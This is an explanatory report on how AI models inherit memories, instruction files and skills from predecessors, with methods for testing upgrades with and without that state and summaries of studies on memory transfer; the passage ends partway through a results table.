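# Evaluating new AI models that inherit memory and skills built by earlier models

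## What does a new model inherit from the one it replaces?

Many AI products now combine a language model with a growing store of facts about the user, standing instructions, saved procedures and old conversations. Companies replace the model often, sometimes every few months, but usually keep the stored material, so the new model works with text and code it did not write. Inherited state means the memories, instruction files and skills that remain from an earlier model after a new one replaces it.

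Suppose a software team's coding agent switches to a new model overnight. The agent still has the old model's notes about the code, such as which build command works and which test fails at random. The project's main folder still contains the instruction file and thirty saved procedures for jobs like publishing a release or migrating a database. Nobody has reviewed any of this for the new model, but the agent loads the notes and the instruction file before the team types its first request.

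The harness is the program around a model that gives it tools, loads its state and runs it as an agent. Claude Code, the coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, is a harness that runs Anthropic's Claude models. A language model keeps nothing from one session to the next, so anything it seems to remember is text the harness has given it. The writer of a piece of state is the model that produced it, and the reader is the model that later uses it. Until an upgrade, the writer and reader are usually the same model. People also write some of the state, often to correct a habit of the model they were using, and those corrections stay in place after the habit is gone.

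### The kinds of state

User memories are kept in a memory store, a set of records of past sessions saved outside the model that the harness loads or searches in later sessions. OpenAI's ChatGPT has had one since April 2024. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the original version wrote memories only during a conversation and needed a strong cue, such as a request to remember a coming trip. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, called dreaming, that writes memories from past chats. The system that OpenAI rebuilt in June 2026 is based on that process and also revises earlier memories, so that once July is over, a planned July trip to Singapore becomes a trip the user took. The model that runs the background process writes these memories, and it need not be the model the user talks to. After an upgrade, the store may therefore hold old entries alongside ones that a newer model has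 revised.

According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT looks for relevant context when that is likely to improve the response, so it does not consult all this material for every answer. The sources can include past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. If the choice of what is relevant depends on the model, two models with the same store can end up using different parts of it.

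Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes Claude's memory as a store divided into topics, which Claude updates while the user chats, with a separate memory for each project. An older version summarized the user's conversations once every 24 hours. When Anthropic moved users to the new format in 2026, it let them export the old memory until September 9 and paste back anything that seemed to be missing. Because the memory store can change as well as the model, a user who notices a difference may have trouble telling which one changed.

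Claude Code has a version of this called auto memory. Anthropic describes it as notes that Claude writes for itself from the user's corrections and preferences, such as build commands and lessons from debugging. In the version documented in spring 2026, the harness loaded the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes file at the start of every session. If the file is longer than that, a new model automatically receives the beginning of its predecessor's notes but has to look up the rest.

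A project instruction file is a text file of standing guidance that the harness loads whenever the agent works on that project. People write most of it. Claude Code's is called CLAUDE.md, and Anthropic says the agent can also read AGENTS.md, a similar file that other companies' agents use, so models from different companies can use the same instructions without anyone moving them. The file stays the same when the model is upgraded because it is stored with the project's other files. Its effect can still change, because Claude treats the file as context and the harness does not enforce it, so the result depends on how the model interprets the instructions. Blocking an action whatever the model decides requires a hook, a check that the harness runs before the model uses a tool and that works the same way under any model.

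Older instruction files may also contain saved memories. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), the company used to encourage Claude Code users to save things to memory with a shortcut that added them to CLAUDE.md, and only later had the model save memories automatically. An older file can therefore mix deliberate rules with quick notes, and a new model has little information to distinguish them.

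Skills are saved procedures that an agent can load and follow on later tasks, and a set of them is a skill library. A skill written as text is like a short manual that explains, for example, how a team reviews code or checks a finished change. Claude Code loads a skill only when a task seems to call for it, and Anthropic advises splitting long skills into several files so that the model can open just the part it needs. Both people and models write skills. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* says that this model, released in June 2026, is good at updating skills as it works, but warns that skills written for earlier models can make its output worse. Upgrading the model doesn't change the skill library, but the new model may pick different skills from it than the old one did, and may rewrite some of them within the first week.

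A skill can also be code, such as a script that converts a data file or deploys a website. The script runs the same way whichever model starts it, but the upgrade changes when the model uses the script, what inputs it supplies, and whether it notices that the result is wrong. Code can also transfer ability in a way that text can't, because a model can use a script that it could not have written.

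A new model may inherit a search index, which is easy to overlook because nobody reads it. A separate embedding model builds the index by turning each stored passage into a list of numbers, and a search returns the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the query. If the company replaces only the model that writes the answers, the index remains valid, though the new model may phrase its queries differently and retrieve different passages. If the company replaces the embedding model, the old numbers no longer match those of new queries, so the new embedding model has to process every stored passage again.

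Finally, a new model inherits the raw transcripts of the user's past sessions with the old model. Claude searches these on request. A new model can also use them to write its own memory store. Anthropic suggests having Fable 5 review past sessions and save the main lessons as notes. Similarly, if a user turns ChatGPT's memory off and later on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from the chats that remain. In both Claude and ChatGPT, a memory can remain after the chat it came from is gone, and later models then can't check the memory against that chat.

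When OpenAI shuts down a base model, it also shuts down the fine-tuned versions, which customers have trained further on their own examples. Those customers lose what they trained into the model's weights, though they can still use anything they wrote down as text with the new model.

### State from a rival's product

Inherited state can also come from another company's model. In *Switch to Claude without starting over*, Anthropic promises new customers that "your first conversation feels like your hundredth." Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* tells the user to paste a prepared request into the old assistant. The request asks for every stored memory, the user's instructions, and the user's corrections to the assistant's behavior. The user then copies the answer into Claude, which extracts what it takes to be the key information and stores it as separate entries.

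An imported memory has thus had at least two writers, the old assistant and then Claude, and either may have left something out. Anthropic calls the feature experimental and says that Claude might not keep personal details unrelated to work. The prepared request covers the date of each entry, where there is one, but not which model wrote it. Google's import takes in more. *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* explains how to upload full chat histories from ChatGPT and Claude to Gemini, Google's own assistant, so the new model at least has the original conversations to work from.

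### How often the model changes

Anthropic and OpenAI publish retirement dates for the models that outside developers build on. The table's dates come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and OpenAI's equivalent schedule, as of November 2026. A model's lifetime runs from the date in its version name to its retirement.

| Model | Version date | Retirement date | Lifetime | Recommended replacement |
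|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 19, 2025 | February 19, 2026 | 12 months | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 14, 2025 | June 15, 2026 | 13 months | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | August 5, 2026 | 12 months | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | November 30, 2026 | 14 months | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 16 months | GPT-6.1 Sol |
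| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | August 6, 2024 | January 14, 2027 | 29 months | GPT-6 Luna |

These are the latest dates on which a developer can switch, and many will switch sooner. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. OpenAI normally gives six months for generally available models, though a preview model may get as little as two weeks. The recommended replacement is often several versions newer. A developer who uses GPT-5 until the last date and then switches to the recommended GPT-6.1 gives it sixteen months of notes that no model in between has read or edited.

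Models change faster inside ChatGPT, where OpenAI chooses which ones to offer. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026 and GPT-5.1 in March, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. It retired GPT-4.5 in June, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. Paying users then got an updated GPT-5.6 in August and GPT-6 in October. In the parts of ChatGPT meant for longer tasks and programming, GPT-6.1 Sol began to arrive one week after GPT-6 Sol. Half a dozen models may have read a memory that a user saved in April 2024 and never deleted.

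At each retirement, OpenAI moved existing conversations to a newer model. It also automatically moved custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions, to the closest equivalent model. OpenAI now plans to retire custom GPTs and offer a way to turn them into plugins, which are packages that can combine instructions with connected apps. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*, the original GPT becomes read-only once its owner has migrated it. Instructions that someone wrote for GPT-4o could therefore still be in use after OpenAI has retired both the model and custom GPTs.

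OpenAI and Anthropic both present the carry-over as a benefit, and for most users it probably is. OpenAI's *What to expect when models change* tells users that retained context helps keep conversations grounded in what they have already shared. Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* advises users to turn on memory and the search of past chats so that a new model can adapt at once. Users who miss an old model's manner can also create inherited state deliberately, by asking Claude to review the conversations they liked best and write instructions for itself from them.

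### Testing with and without the state

In an empty-state test, the model starts with no memories, instruction files or skills from earlier use. In an inherited-state test, the new model starts with state written under an earlier model. ChatGPT users can try a rough version of both in temporary chats, which can either use existing memories, custom instructions and plugins or go without them. Neither kind of temporary chat creates or updates memories. Asking the same question in both gives some idea of what the stored material contributes.

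A fair comparison needs a snapshot, a frozen and dated copy of the state, so that each model works from the same material. Otherwise the store may change between tests, as ChatGPT's does whenever the background process revises it. The snapshot also needs to include material the user can't see. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's memory summary leaves out some of the details and sources that the assistant can draw on.

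The difference between the tests matters most for inability arguments, which hold that a model is acceptable to release because it cannot do a specified dangerous thing, such as breaking into a well-defended network without expert help. The evidence is usually a series of tests in which people try hard to get the model to do it and the model fails. Those failures are evidence about the model with the tools and notes it had during the tests. If it later has a library of tried scripts and a record of which approaches failed, it may succeed, so the people deciding whether to release it need to judge how much of the argument would still hold.

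State can also pass to a weaker model. When ChatGPT users reached their limit for GPT-5.5 Instant in July 2026, a smaller model, GPT-5.5 Instant Mini, took over. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that several recent Claude models have safety classifiers that can decline a request, which the developer can then send to another Claude model. Requests declined for Fable 5 can go to Opus 4.8, which is older and less capable. Because the request includes whatever memories and instructions the harness had loaded, Opus 4.8 may read notes that Fable 5 wrote. Anthropic also applies automatic switching to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, including in Claude Code, so the model reading the notes can change in the middle of a session. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, can use the same fallback and records which model served each response. Without that record, a tester could credit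 Fable 5 with answers that came from Opus 4.8.

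## How can the effect of inherited state be separated from the effect of the new model?

When an upgraded agent does better than the old one, the improvement may come from the new model, from the notes and skills the old model left behind, or from the two together. A single before-and-after comparison isn't enough to separate these effects, so a tester has to run both models on the same tasks, with and without the old state.

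Y(m, s) is the score of model m with state s, where A is the old model and B is the new one. The four basic cells of the comparison are Y(A, empty), Y(A, A's state), Y(B, empty) and Y(B, A's state). A fifth cell, Y(B, B's state), is the own-state baseline, which is B's score with state that B built from the same experience.

Each cell with state runs on a snapshot, which the agent must not be able to change during the test. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu et al., 2026), a study of agents whose memory grows over time, ran a fixed set of requests on read-only snapshots, then repeated each request with no memory, keeping the model and its settings the same. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu et al., 2026) also froze the agent's saved material, and switched off access to it for the comparison run. Switching off access is a good way to run the empty cells, since nothing else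 about the agent changes.

### The two formulas

The upgrade interaction is how much more, or less, the new model gains from the old state than the old model did:

upgrade interaction = [Y(B, A's state) − Y(B, empty)] − [Y(A, A's state) − Y(A, empty)]

If the interaction is zero, a tester could have predicted the upgraded agent's score by adding the separate gains from the new model and the state. The interaction is positive if, for example, A's notes describe an approach that A could never finish but B can. It is negative if the notes mostly contain things B would have worked out anyway, such as which build command to use.

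Sometimes the effects do roughly add. *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026) applies the same formula to two methods of repairing low-level code for accelerator chips, under two models. One method led by 22.2 points with one model and by 18.5 with the other, so the interaction was only −3.7 points. The effects of skills look less predictable across models. In *Signal or Noise?*, Yang and Fan (2026) tested 31 public web-development skills on four models, using 117 pairings of a skill with a suitable project. A pairing's effect on one model was almost uncorrelated with its effect on another, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.12.

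Retained performance compares the inherited state with what B could have built for itself:

retained performance = [Y(B, A's state) − chance] / [Y(B, B's state) − chance]

Chance is the score from guessing, which is 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options and about zero when the agent has to produce working code. The ratio comes from *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026). It shows whether B would do better with state of its own, which is useful to know before paying to rebuild a memory store.

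### An invented example

Suppose a developer requires stronger safeguards for any model that completes more than 40% of a set of hacking tasks. Model B is about to replace Model A, which has built up notes and scripts over a year of use. All the numbers are invented, and chance is zero.

| | Empty state | A's state | B's own state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 12% | 20% | not needed |
| Model B | 18% | 47% | 55% |

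B scores 18% in the empty-state test, far below the 40% threshold, but 47% with A's state. Adding the separate effects of the state and the new model doesn't predict this result. A scores 12% without the state, the state adds 8 points to A's score, and the new model adds 6 points without any state, so the predicted score is 12 + 8 + 6 = 26%, also well below the threshold. The 21-point gap between the prediction and the result is the interaction, since the state adds 29 points to B's score and 8 to A's. Retained performance is 47/55, or 0.85.

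A tester who has run the 47% cell can see that B has a problem without the interaction. The interaction explains why the less demanding tests missed the problem and gives some idea of how risky it would be to skip that cell at the next upgrade. Retained performance doesn't show whether a score meets the threshold, since scores of 17% and 20% would also produce 0.85.

The two measures can also diverge in real data. In *GRASP*, Moll, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) had models build small skill libraries for work on a simulated hospital-records system, and then gave the libraries to other models. Their scores fill all five cells with gpt-oss-120b as A and GPT-5.4 as B. On familiar types of task, A went from 40.6% to 88.8% with its own library. B went from 45.1% to 72.4% with A's library, and reached 85.4% with its own. The interaction was therefore about −21 points and retained performance was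 0.85, the same ratio as in the invented example with the opposite interaction. On unfamiliar types of task, the interaction was about +2 points, but retained performance was only 0.64. The exact values are uncertain because some of these scores varied a lot between training runs (the 72.4% has a standard deviation of 15.8 points).

### How certain is the result?

Suppose each cell of the invented example used 100 tasks, with different tasks in every cell. For a cell with success rate p, the sampling variance is p(1 − p)/100. Adding the four variances and taking the square root gives the interaction a standard error of 8.1 points. Multiplying this by 1.96, the usual method described in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), gives a 95% interval of 21 ± 16 points, or 5 to 37.

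So the tester can be fairly confident that there is some interaction, but can't tell how big it is. The 47% score has an interval of about 37% to 57%, which includes the 40% threshold. Retained performance could be from about 0.65 to 1.12, so these tests can't establish that B loses anything by using A's state.

An interaction is harder to measure precisely than a simple difference between two scores because it combines the noise of four. If the cells are about equally noisy, an interaction needs twice as many tasks per cell to reach the same precision, and four times as many runs in all. Halving the ±16 would take 400 tasks per cell.

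Running the same 100 tasks in every cell is a cheaper way to narrow the interval. Tasks that are hard for A are often hard for B too, and this shared difficulty can largely cancel out. The tester calculates an interaction for each task from its four results, and bases the interval on how much those values vary. Suppose 12 tasks are solved in all four cells, 6 in every cell except A's empty one, 2 only in the two cells with A's state, and 27 only by B with A's state. The remaining 53 are not solved in any cell. The cell scores and the interaction of 21 points are the same as before, but the interval shrinks to about ±10.5. Real results will be less orderly, and the interval will usually shrink less.

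Repeating each task also helps, because a model may solve it on one attempt and fail on the next. In Miller's example of two models on 198 shared questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one cuts the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends the paired method to more than two conditions and adds a correction for many comparisons.

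It also helps to run a comparison whose true answer is known to be zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a check that compares two samples from the same model. The equivalent here is to use A in both roles. If that produces a large interaction, something is wrong with the test.

### One state is one data point

All the intervals above describe how results might vary across other tasks on the same state, and they are very little evidence about other states. For example, A might have saved one excellent script during its year of use, and B might solve thirty tasks with it. Those thirty successes are good evidence about that script, but another customer's copy of A may never have written it.

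States differ even when the same process produces them. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated identical runs of agents that write memories as they work through web-browsing tasks. On one set of 180 tasks, the gap between the best and worst of three runs was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 points with a memory method called ReasoningBank. Task order also mattered. On a larger set of tasks, the agent averaged 56.3% with ReasoningBank in the usual order and 49.8% in a shuffled order, below the 54.8% it scored without memory.

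For a claim about inherited state in general, each state counts as one data point, where a state is one snapshot with the history behind it. The tester averages the task results within each state and calculates the uncertainty from the differences between states. Goyal and Ray did this with 48 histories of 160 questions each, so they had 48 data points, not 7,680.

Suppose the true interaction varies from state to state with a standard deviation of 15 points. A test with 1,000 tasks per cell on a single state would leave the average interaction uncertain by about ±30 points. Spreading the same 1,000 tasks over ten states would reduce that to about ±11 points. With only one state, the tester also could not estimate how much the interaction varies between states.

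Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found the same limit for harnesses. Across 22 benchmarks that had too few harnesses, even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097 on a scale from 0 to 1. More data can even make the error harder to notice. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), when an analysis leaves out a source of variation, ordinary 95% intervals contain the true value less often as the sample grows, because they keep shrinking around a number that may be wrong.

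Tasks are the right unit if the decision concerns one state, as when a company upgrades its own agent. A developer releasing a model to millions of users needs to test it with many states, and choosing those states is a separate problem.

### What can mislead

Scores can't go above 100%. If A improves from 50% to 80% with its notes and B already scores 90% without them, B can gain at most 10 points, so the interaction will be −20 points or lower however well B uses the notes. Harder tasks are the best remedy. Checking the result in odds (successes divided by failures) also helps, because an interaction in percentage points can disappear on another scale. The interaction remains in the invented example, where A's state multiplies A's odds of success by 1.8 and B's by 4.0. If it had multiplied B's odds by only 1.8, B would have scored 29% instead of 47%. Percentages are still the right scale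 for the release decision because the developer set the threshold in percentages.

Retained performance is unreliable when B does badly with its own state. If B solves 4 tasks out of 100 with its own state and 6 with A's, the ratio is 1.5, but two lucky runs could explain the difference. Goyal and Ray therefore use the ratio only when the own-state score is at least 20 points above chance. Even a reliable ratio of 1 doesn't show that the state is useful. B would also get 1 if it scored 50% with A's state, with its own and with none, which is a good reason to report the no-state score alongside the ratio.

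A new harness that arrives with the new model creates another problem. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran five models under each of five harnesses on 107 medical tasks. The harness and its interaction with the model accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. Safety scores may depend less on the harness on average, but they can still change sharply. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that the harness accounted for about 0.5% of the variation overall, but that its effect reached up to 47.5 points for one model on one benchmark.

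The interaction formula cancels out any harness effect that is the same with and without state, as long as both of B's cells use the new harness and both of A's use the old one. But if the new harness loads 400 lines of notes where the old one loaded 200, any benefit from the extra lines will appear to come from B. *HEPTABench* (2026), a framework for testing agents in particle physics, measures the effect of a set of skills while holding the task, model, provider and harness fixed. For an upgrade, that means running all five cells under one harness, then repeating B's cells under the harness that will ship.

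Inherited state also makes the model's input longer, which can change the score regardless of what the text contains. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that five models did between 13.9% and 85% worse on longer inputs, even when they could retrieve all the information they needed. Length may affect newer models less, but it may then affect A and B by different amounts, and that difference would look like an interaction.

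The standard control is irrelevant text of the same length as the inherited state. Yang and Fan found that relevant skills lowered Claude Sonnet 4's score by 4.2 points on average and irrelevant ones lowered it by 3.3, so most of the drop came from length. GPT-5.1 lost 1.3 points with relevant skills and only 0.2 with irrelevant ones, which suggests that the content caused most of its drop. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) reports pass rates of 67.5% with data-science skills, 66.9% with equally long advice about office supplies and 68.3% with neither. But content can matter a great deal when the model lacks the knowledge. *SkillCenter* (2026), which also used irrelevant skills as a control, found that hand-matched skills made a decisive difference on tasks whose conventions appeared nowhere else.

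Replacing the empty state with filler in the interaction formula isolates the effect of the inherited content from the effect of its length. The original formula still matters for release decisions, because users get both.

Studies of transfer often swap state both ways, giving A's to B and B's to A. If B loses 12 points with A's notes and A gains 10 with B's, the average change is −1, which hides both effects. Goyal and Ray found this kind of cancellation with notes that models had written, and they advise testing each direction separately. For an upgrade from A to B, the main result is how B performs with A's state. How A performs with B's state also matters if the product can fall back to the old model.

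## Can a new model use the memories its predecessor wrote?

A new model can usually read its predecessor's memories easily, but it can't recover facts the predecessor never wrote down. To measure how much this matters, Goyal and Ray, who introduced the retained-performance ratio, scripted 48 histories of fictional events and wrote 160 questions about each. Some questions ask for a plain fact, while others involve facts that changed, contradict each other or need combining. The answers are random codes, so no model can guess them or know them from training, and a program can mark every answer without a human or AI judge.

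They stored each history in four ways. The simplest was the full transcript, which the reader read in full for every question. For the search system, they cut the transcript into chunks of about 512 characters, and an embedding model picked the eight closest to each question. For free-form notes, the writer compressed the history into at most 128 KiB of text (about 130,000 characters) and chose what to keep. For fixed-schema records, the writer filled in a form with the same fields for every model. A record might contain a project's name, the word "deadline" and a date.

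Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, wrote notes and records for every history. Each then answered the questions using what it had written and, separately, what the other had written. No model wrote the transcript or the search chunks, so each of these has only one score per reader.

| Storage format | Llama, own state | Llama, Qwen's state | Qwen, own state | Qwen, Llama's state |
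|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form notes | 37.6% | 47.5% | 47.2% | 33.9% |
| Fixed-schema records | 84.6% | 84.5% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Search over transcript chunks | 53.5% | no writer | 56.5% | no writer |
| Full transcript | 71.2% | no writer | 91.1% | no writer |

With free-form notes, the swap lowers Qwen's score by 13.3 points and raises Llama's by 9.9. Retained performance is about 0.72 for Qwen and 1.26 for Llama. The average is almost exactly 1 because the loss and the gain nearly cancel.

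Goyal and Ray fixed four hypotheses in a digitally signed file before collecting their main results, and two of them failed because of this averaging. The first was that a swap would reduce the retained performance of notes by more than five points, and the second was that notes would lose at least five points more than fixed-schema records. Both predictions were about the average of the two directions, and both estimates were about −1.5 points. The hypotheses that were supported concerned search indexes and repair.

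Both models score about 47% with Qwen's notes and much lower with Llama's. Qwen writes better notes. In a trial with a slightly larger space limit, its notes kept 85.6% of the evidence needed for the questions, while Llama's kept 64.5% despite using more space.

This result looks different under the two measures from the previous section. A model with no memory scores about zero on random codes, so the upgrade interaction for a move from Llama to Qwen is 33.9 − 37.6, or −3.7 points. Qwen benefits nearly as much from Llama's notes as Llama does. A developer who checked only that the old notes still worked would miss the 13.3 points that Qwen could gain by taking its own notes. Most upgrades are probably more like this one than the reverse, since the new model usually writes better notes.

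Fixed-schema records barely change, by 0.11 points at most. The schema specifies what to record and where, so the writer only fills in the values. But Goyal and Ray designed the schema around the kinds of event in their own histories, and it had a place for everything the questions would ask about. A schema for a real user's life or a real software project would miss things. The models also look up records differently from notes, which may explain some of the gap between the two formats.

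### Where the information goes missing

To find out why the scores fall short of 100%, Goyal and Ray first gave the reader the exact stored items that bore on the question, so it no longer had to search. Any improvement shows how much error came from search. They then gave it the original event, and any further improvement shows how much error came from information the writer lost when creating the state. The remaining error comes from the reader or from the difficulty of the questions.

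| Source of error | Free-form notes | Search over transcript chunks |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 46.7 points (80%) | 0.5 points (1%) |
| Search | 3.6 points (6%) | 36.4 points (81%) |
| Reader and questions | 8.1 points (14%) | 8.1 points (18%) |
| Total | 58.4 points | 45.0 points |

The new model's reading of the memories is rarely the main problem. With notes, the fact is usually missing or garbled before the new model reads them. With the search system, the fact is in the store, but the search retrieves the needed evidence only about 60% of the time. The search system was deliberately basic, with no keyword search and no second model to re-rank the results, and a better one would miss less evidence.

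Rewriting Llama's notes in Qwen's style changed the score by −1.2 points, which suggests that Qwen's difficulty was not just with Llama's style. Wording does seem to matter once the facts are present. In *Rosetta Memory*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave several models the same core memory in different wordings and found that the answers varied. They then trained one small model to adapt what the writing model saves and another to adapt it again for the reading model. This beat existing memory methods on three sets of multi-step questions, though each test set had only 62 to 159 questions. The models also took turns within a single task, so a memory was only a few steps old when another model read it. Notes compressed over a year may contain much less information to reword.

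### Search can fail without an error message

An upgrade sometimes includes a new embedding model, and the company then has to rebuild the search index. If it mixes lists of numbers from the old and new embedding models instead, the database will normally report an error when the lists differ in length. When the lengths match, the search still returns results, but they are worse.

Goyal and Ray tested this with two versions of the embedding model bge-large-en, both of which produce lists of 1,024 numbers. They compared the old index, a fully rebuilt one, and one in which half the passages still had their old numbers, as might happen during a gradual conversion.

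| Index | Correct answers | Gain over the old index |
|---|---|---|
| Old embedding model throughout | 42.6% | – |
| Half old, half new | 47.5% | 5.0 points |
| New embedding model throughout | 54.5% | 11.9 points |

The half-converted index gives up more than half of the possible gain. The loss is hard to spot because accuracy still goes up. A team that saw a five-point improvement would have little reason to suspect that it had missed another seven. This was one of the two hypotheses that held, because the 7.0-point gap exceeded the threshold of five.

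When the embedding model changes, developers can build the new index alongside the old one and switch over when it is complete. If the reader changes at the same time, testers can't tell which change affected the results, as with a new harness. They can separate the two effects by running both readers on the old index first, and then on the new one.

### Repairing old memories

Goyal and Ray also had each new model try to repair its inherited state at three levels of spending. They counted a repair as successful if it raised the score to 90% of the own-state baseline.

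Neither model succeeded in rewriting the other's notes from the notes alone in any of the 48 histories. Llama's notes lacked many of the facts, which explains Qwen's failures. Llama's failures are more surprising, because Llama had done better with Qwen's original notes than with its own. The rewriting probably damaged them. In the separate test of rewriting for style, Llama dropped exact identifiers in 46% of its rewrites, and the questions in this study depend on exact codes. A company that lets a new model rewrite its memory store should therefore keep a copy of the original.

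With the original transcripts, Qwen reached the 90% target in 34 of 48 histories, at a median cost of $0.76 per success, and reached 99% in 22. Llama succeeded in none because every attempt hit the output length limit before finishing. A higher limit might have changed that, so the result is weak evidence about which models can do such repairs. It does show that having the transcripts isn't enough if the new model can't finish processing them.

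Repair from transcripts beat repair from notes by 8.9 points, averaged over both directions and all spending levels, which confirmed the last of the four hypotheses. The other formats were much easier to fix. Re-embedding the search chunks with the right model worked in all 96 cases, at about 1.3 cents each. Rebuilding the fixed-schema records also reached the 90% target every time, at almost no cost.

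The obvious lesson is to keep the transcripts, though they may contain things that users don't want a company to keep. Goyal and Ray suggest keeping an encrypted copy, limiting access to it, and deleting it on a schedule. Some memory systems also let the model reading the memories consult the original messages while it answers. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the agent organizes its own notes and every summary links to the original messages. Blocking access to the original messages reduced accuracy on questions about long conversations more than blocking access to the summaries did.

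Stored transcripts also matter for arguments that a new model is unable to do something. Qwen scores 33.9% with Llama's notes and 91.1% with the full transcript of the same events. If a product keeps the transcripts but its release test loads only the old notes, the test could greatly understate what the new model can do after reading the transcripts.

A full comparison takes thousands of answers, so Goyal and Ray tried using 20 of the questions on each history to predict the score on the other 140. The predictions tracked the real scores fairly well, with a correlation of 0.86, but were off by about 10 points on average. They are accurate enough to catch an obviously bad upgrade but would often miss a loss like Qwen's 13 points.

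### Do stronger models have the same problem?

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B are far weaker than the models in current products. They also come from different companies, whereas most upgrades replace a model with a later one from the same company. *ContextFact* (Huang, Cai et al., 2026) tested much stronger models and found a much smaller effect. It combined five writers with five readers on 1,540 questions about long conversations. Changing the writer moved the score by 0.7 to 1.9 points, while changing the reader moved it by 6.8 to 8.1.

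Some of their 25 combinations can stand in for upgrades:

| Old model | New model | Old model, own memories | New model, old model's memories | New model, own memories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-6.1 Sol | 86.8% | 89.0% | 87.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.0 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.9% | 93.3% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.3% | 93.6% | 94.0% |

None of these pairs are consecutive versions of the same model, but in each of the first two, both models come from the same company. In all three pairs, the new model benefits almost as much from the older model's memories as from its own. GPT-6.1 Sol even does about one point better with the older model's memories, though that difference could be chance.

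The choice of writer mattered much less here than in the experiment with Llama and Qwen, probably in part because these writers were stronger. The method of writing may be a bigger reason. ContextFact has the writer make one memory for each fact, with its reasons and outcome. Fixed rules turn phrases such as "last week" into dates before the writer sees the text. In a later pass, the model rereads the original conversation to check which person or object each memory is about. These steps leave the writer less freedom, much as a fixed schema does.

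Comparisons between memory systems support this explanation. When Qwen3.5-27B answered the same 1,540 questions with each system, it scored 86.5% using ContextFact and between 57.3% and 84.3% using the ten rivals that Huang and colleagues tested. The choice of memory system made far more difference than the choice of writer within ContextFact. However, the systems also search their memories differently, so the writing doesn't explain the whole gap.

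The questions also differ. A summary can easily lose an exact random code but is more likely to keep the gist of a conversation, and Huang and colleagues used an AI judge that could accept a differently worded answer. Their result is good evidence that a well-designed memory store can remain useful after an upgrade between strong models. But it covers only one system, and a product that doesn't restrict what notes its model writes may get results closer to those of the experiment with Llama and Qwen.

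### Memories that give advice

Agents also save advice about how to solve problems, and advice that helps one model can be bad for another. In *MemCollab*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models write down lessons from mathematics and programming problems. The researchers then gave each of two small models lessons from either its own attempts or those of a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. The table shows average scores over four tests.

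| Model | No memory | Own lessons | Larger model's lessons | Lessons from comparing both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.1% | 59.8% | 55.0% | 71.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.7% | 45.6% | 36.3% | 53.9% |

On average, the larger model's lessons were worse than none, though not in every case. They helped Llama on one of the programming tests, for instance, but less than its own lessons did. The clearest drop was on a set of competition mathematics problems, where Llama's score fell from 27.4% without memory to 18.8% with the larger model's lessons.

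Chang and colleagues think that such lessons mix what a problem requires with the habits of the model that solved it. Their method, MemCollab, has two models attempt the same problem, compares a good attempt with a worse one, and saves a rule about what to do and what to avoid. The last column shows the scores with these rules. The larger model also improved, from 75.6% with its own lessons to 79.6% with these rules. But the method needs both models to work through the same problems, and some way to tell which attempts are correct. A company would have to run the old tasks again with the new model, and by then the new model would have much of the experience it needs to write its own lessons.

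The naive sharing in this study also ran from a stronger model to weaker ones, as happens when a product falls back to an older model. In an upgrade, memories normally pass from a weaker model to a stronger one. Sharing from stronger to weaker can still help. In *Spatial Memory Agent* (2026), memories from the larger Qwen3.5-122B raised Qwen3.6-27B's score from 54.1% to 63.5% on a test of spatial reasoning for robots.

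*AgenticSTS* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports both outcomes in an experiment with the game Slay the Spire 2. The player climbs a tower floor by floor, building a deck of cards and fighting monsters. A run takes hundreds of decisions, and people win about 16% of runs at the lowest difficulty. The harness builds a fresh prompt for most decisions from the rules, summaries of earlier games and strategy guides, so researchers can easily freeze the summaries and guides and give them to another model.

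Cheng and colleagues built up this memory with Gemini 3.1 Pro, then froze the memory and gave it to two other models. A win scores 100, and a loss scores the floor reached plus about 17 points for each boss beaten.

| Model | Games per condition | Score without memory | Score with Gemini's memory | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 70.4 | 82.1 | +16.6% |
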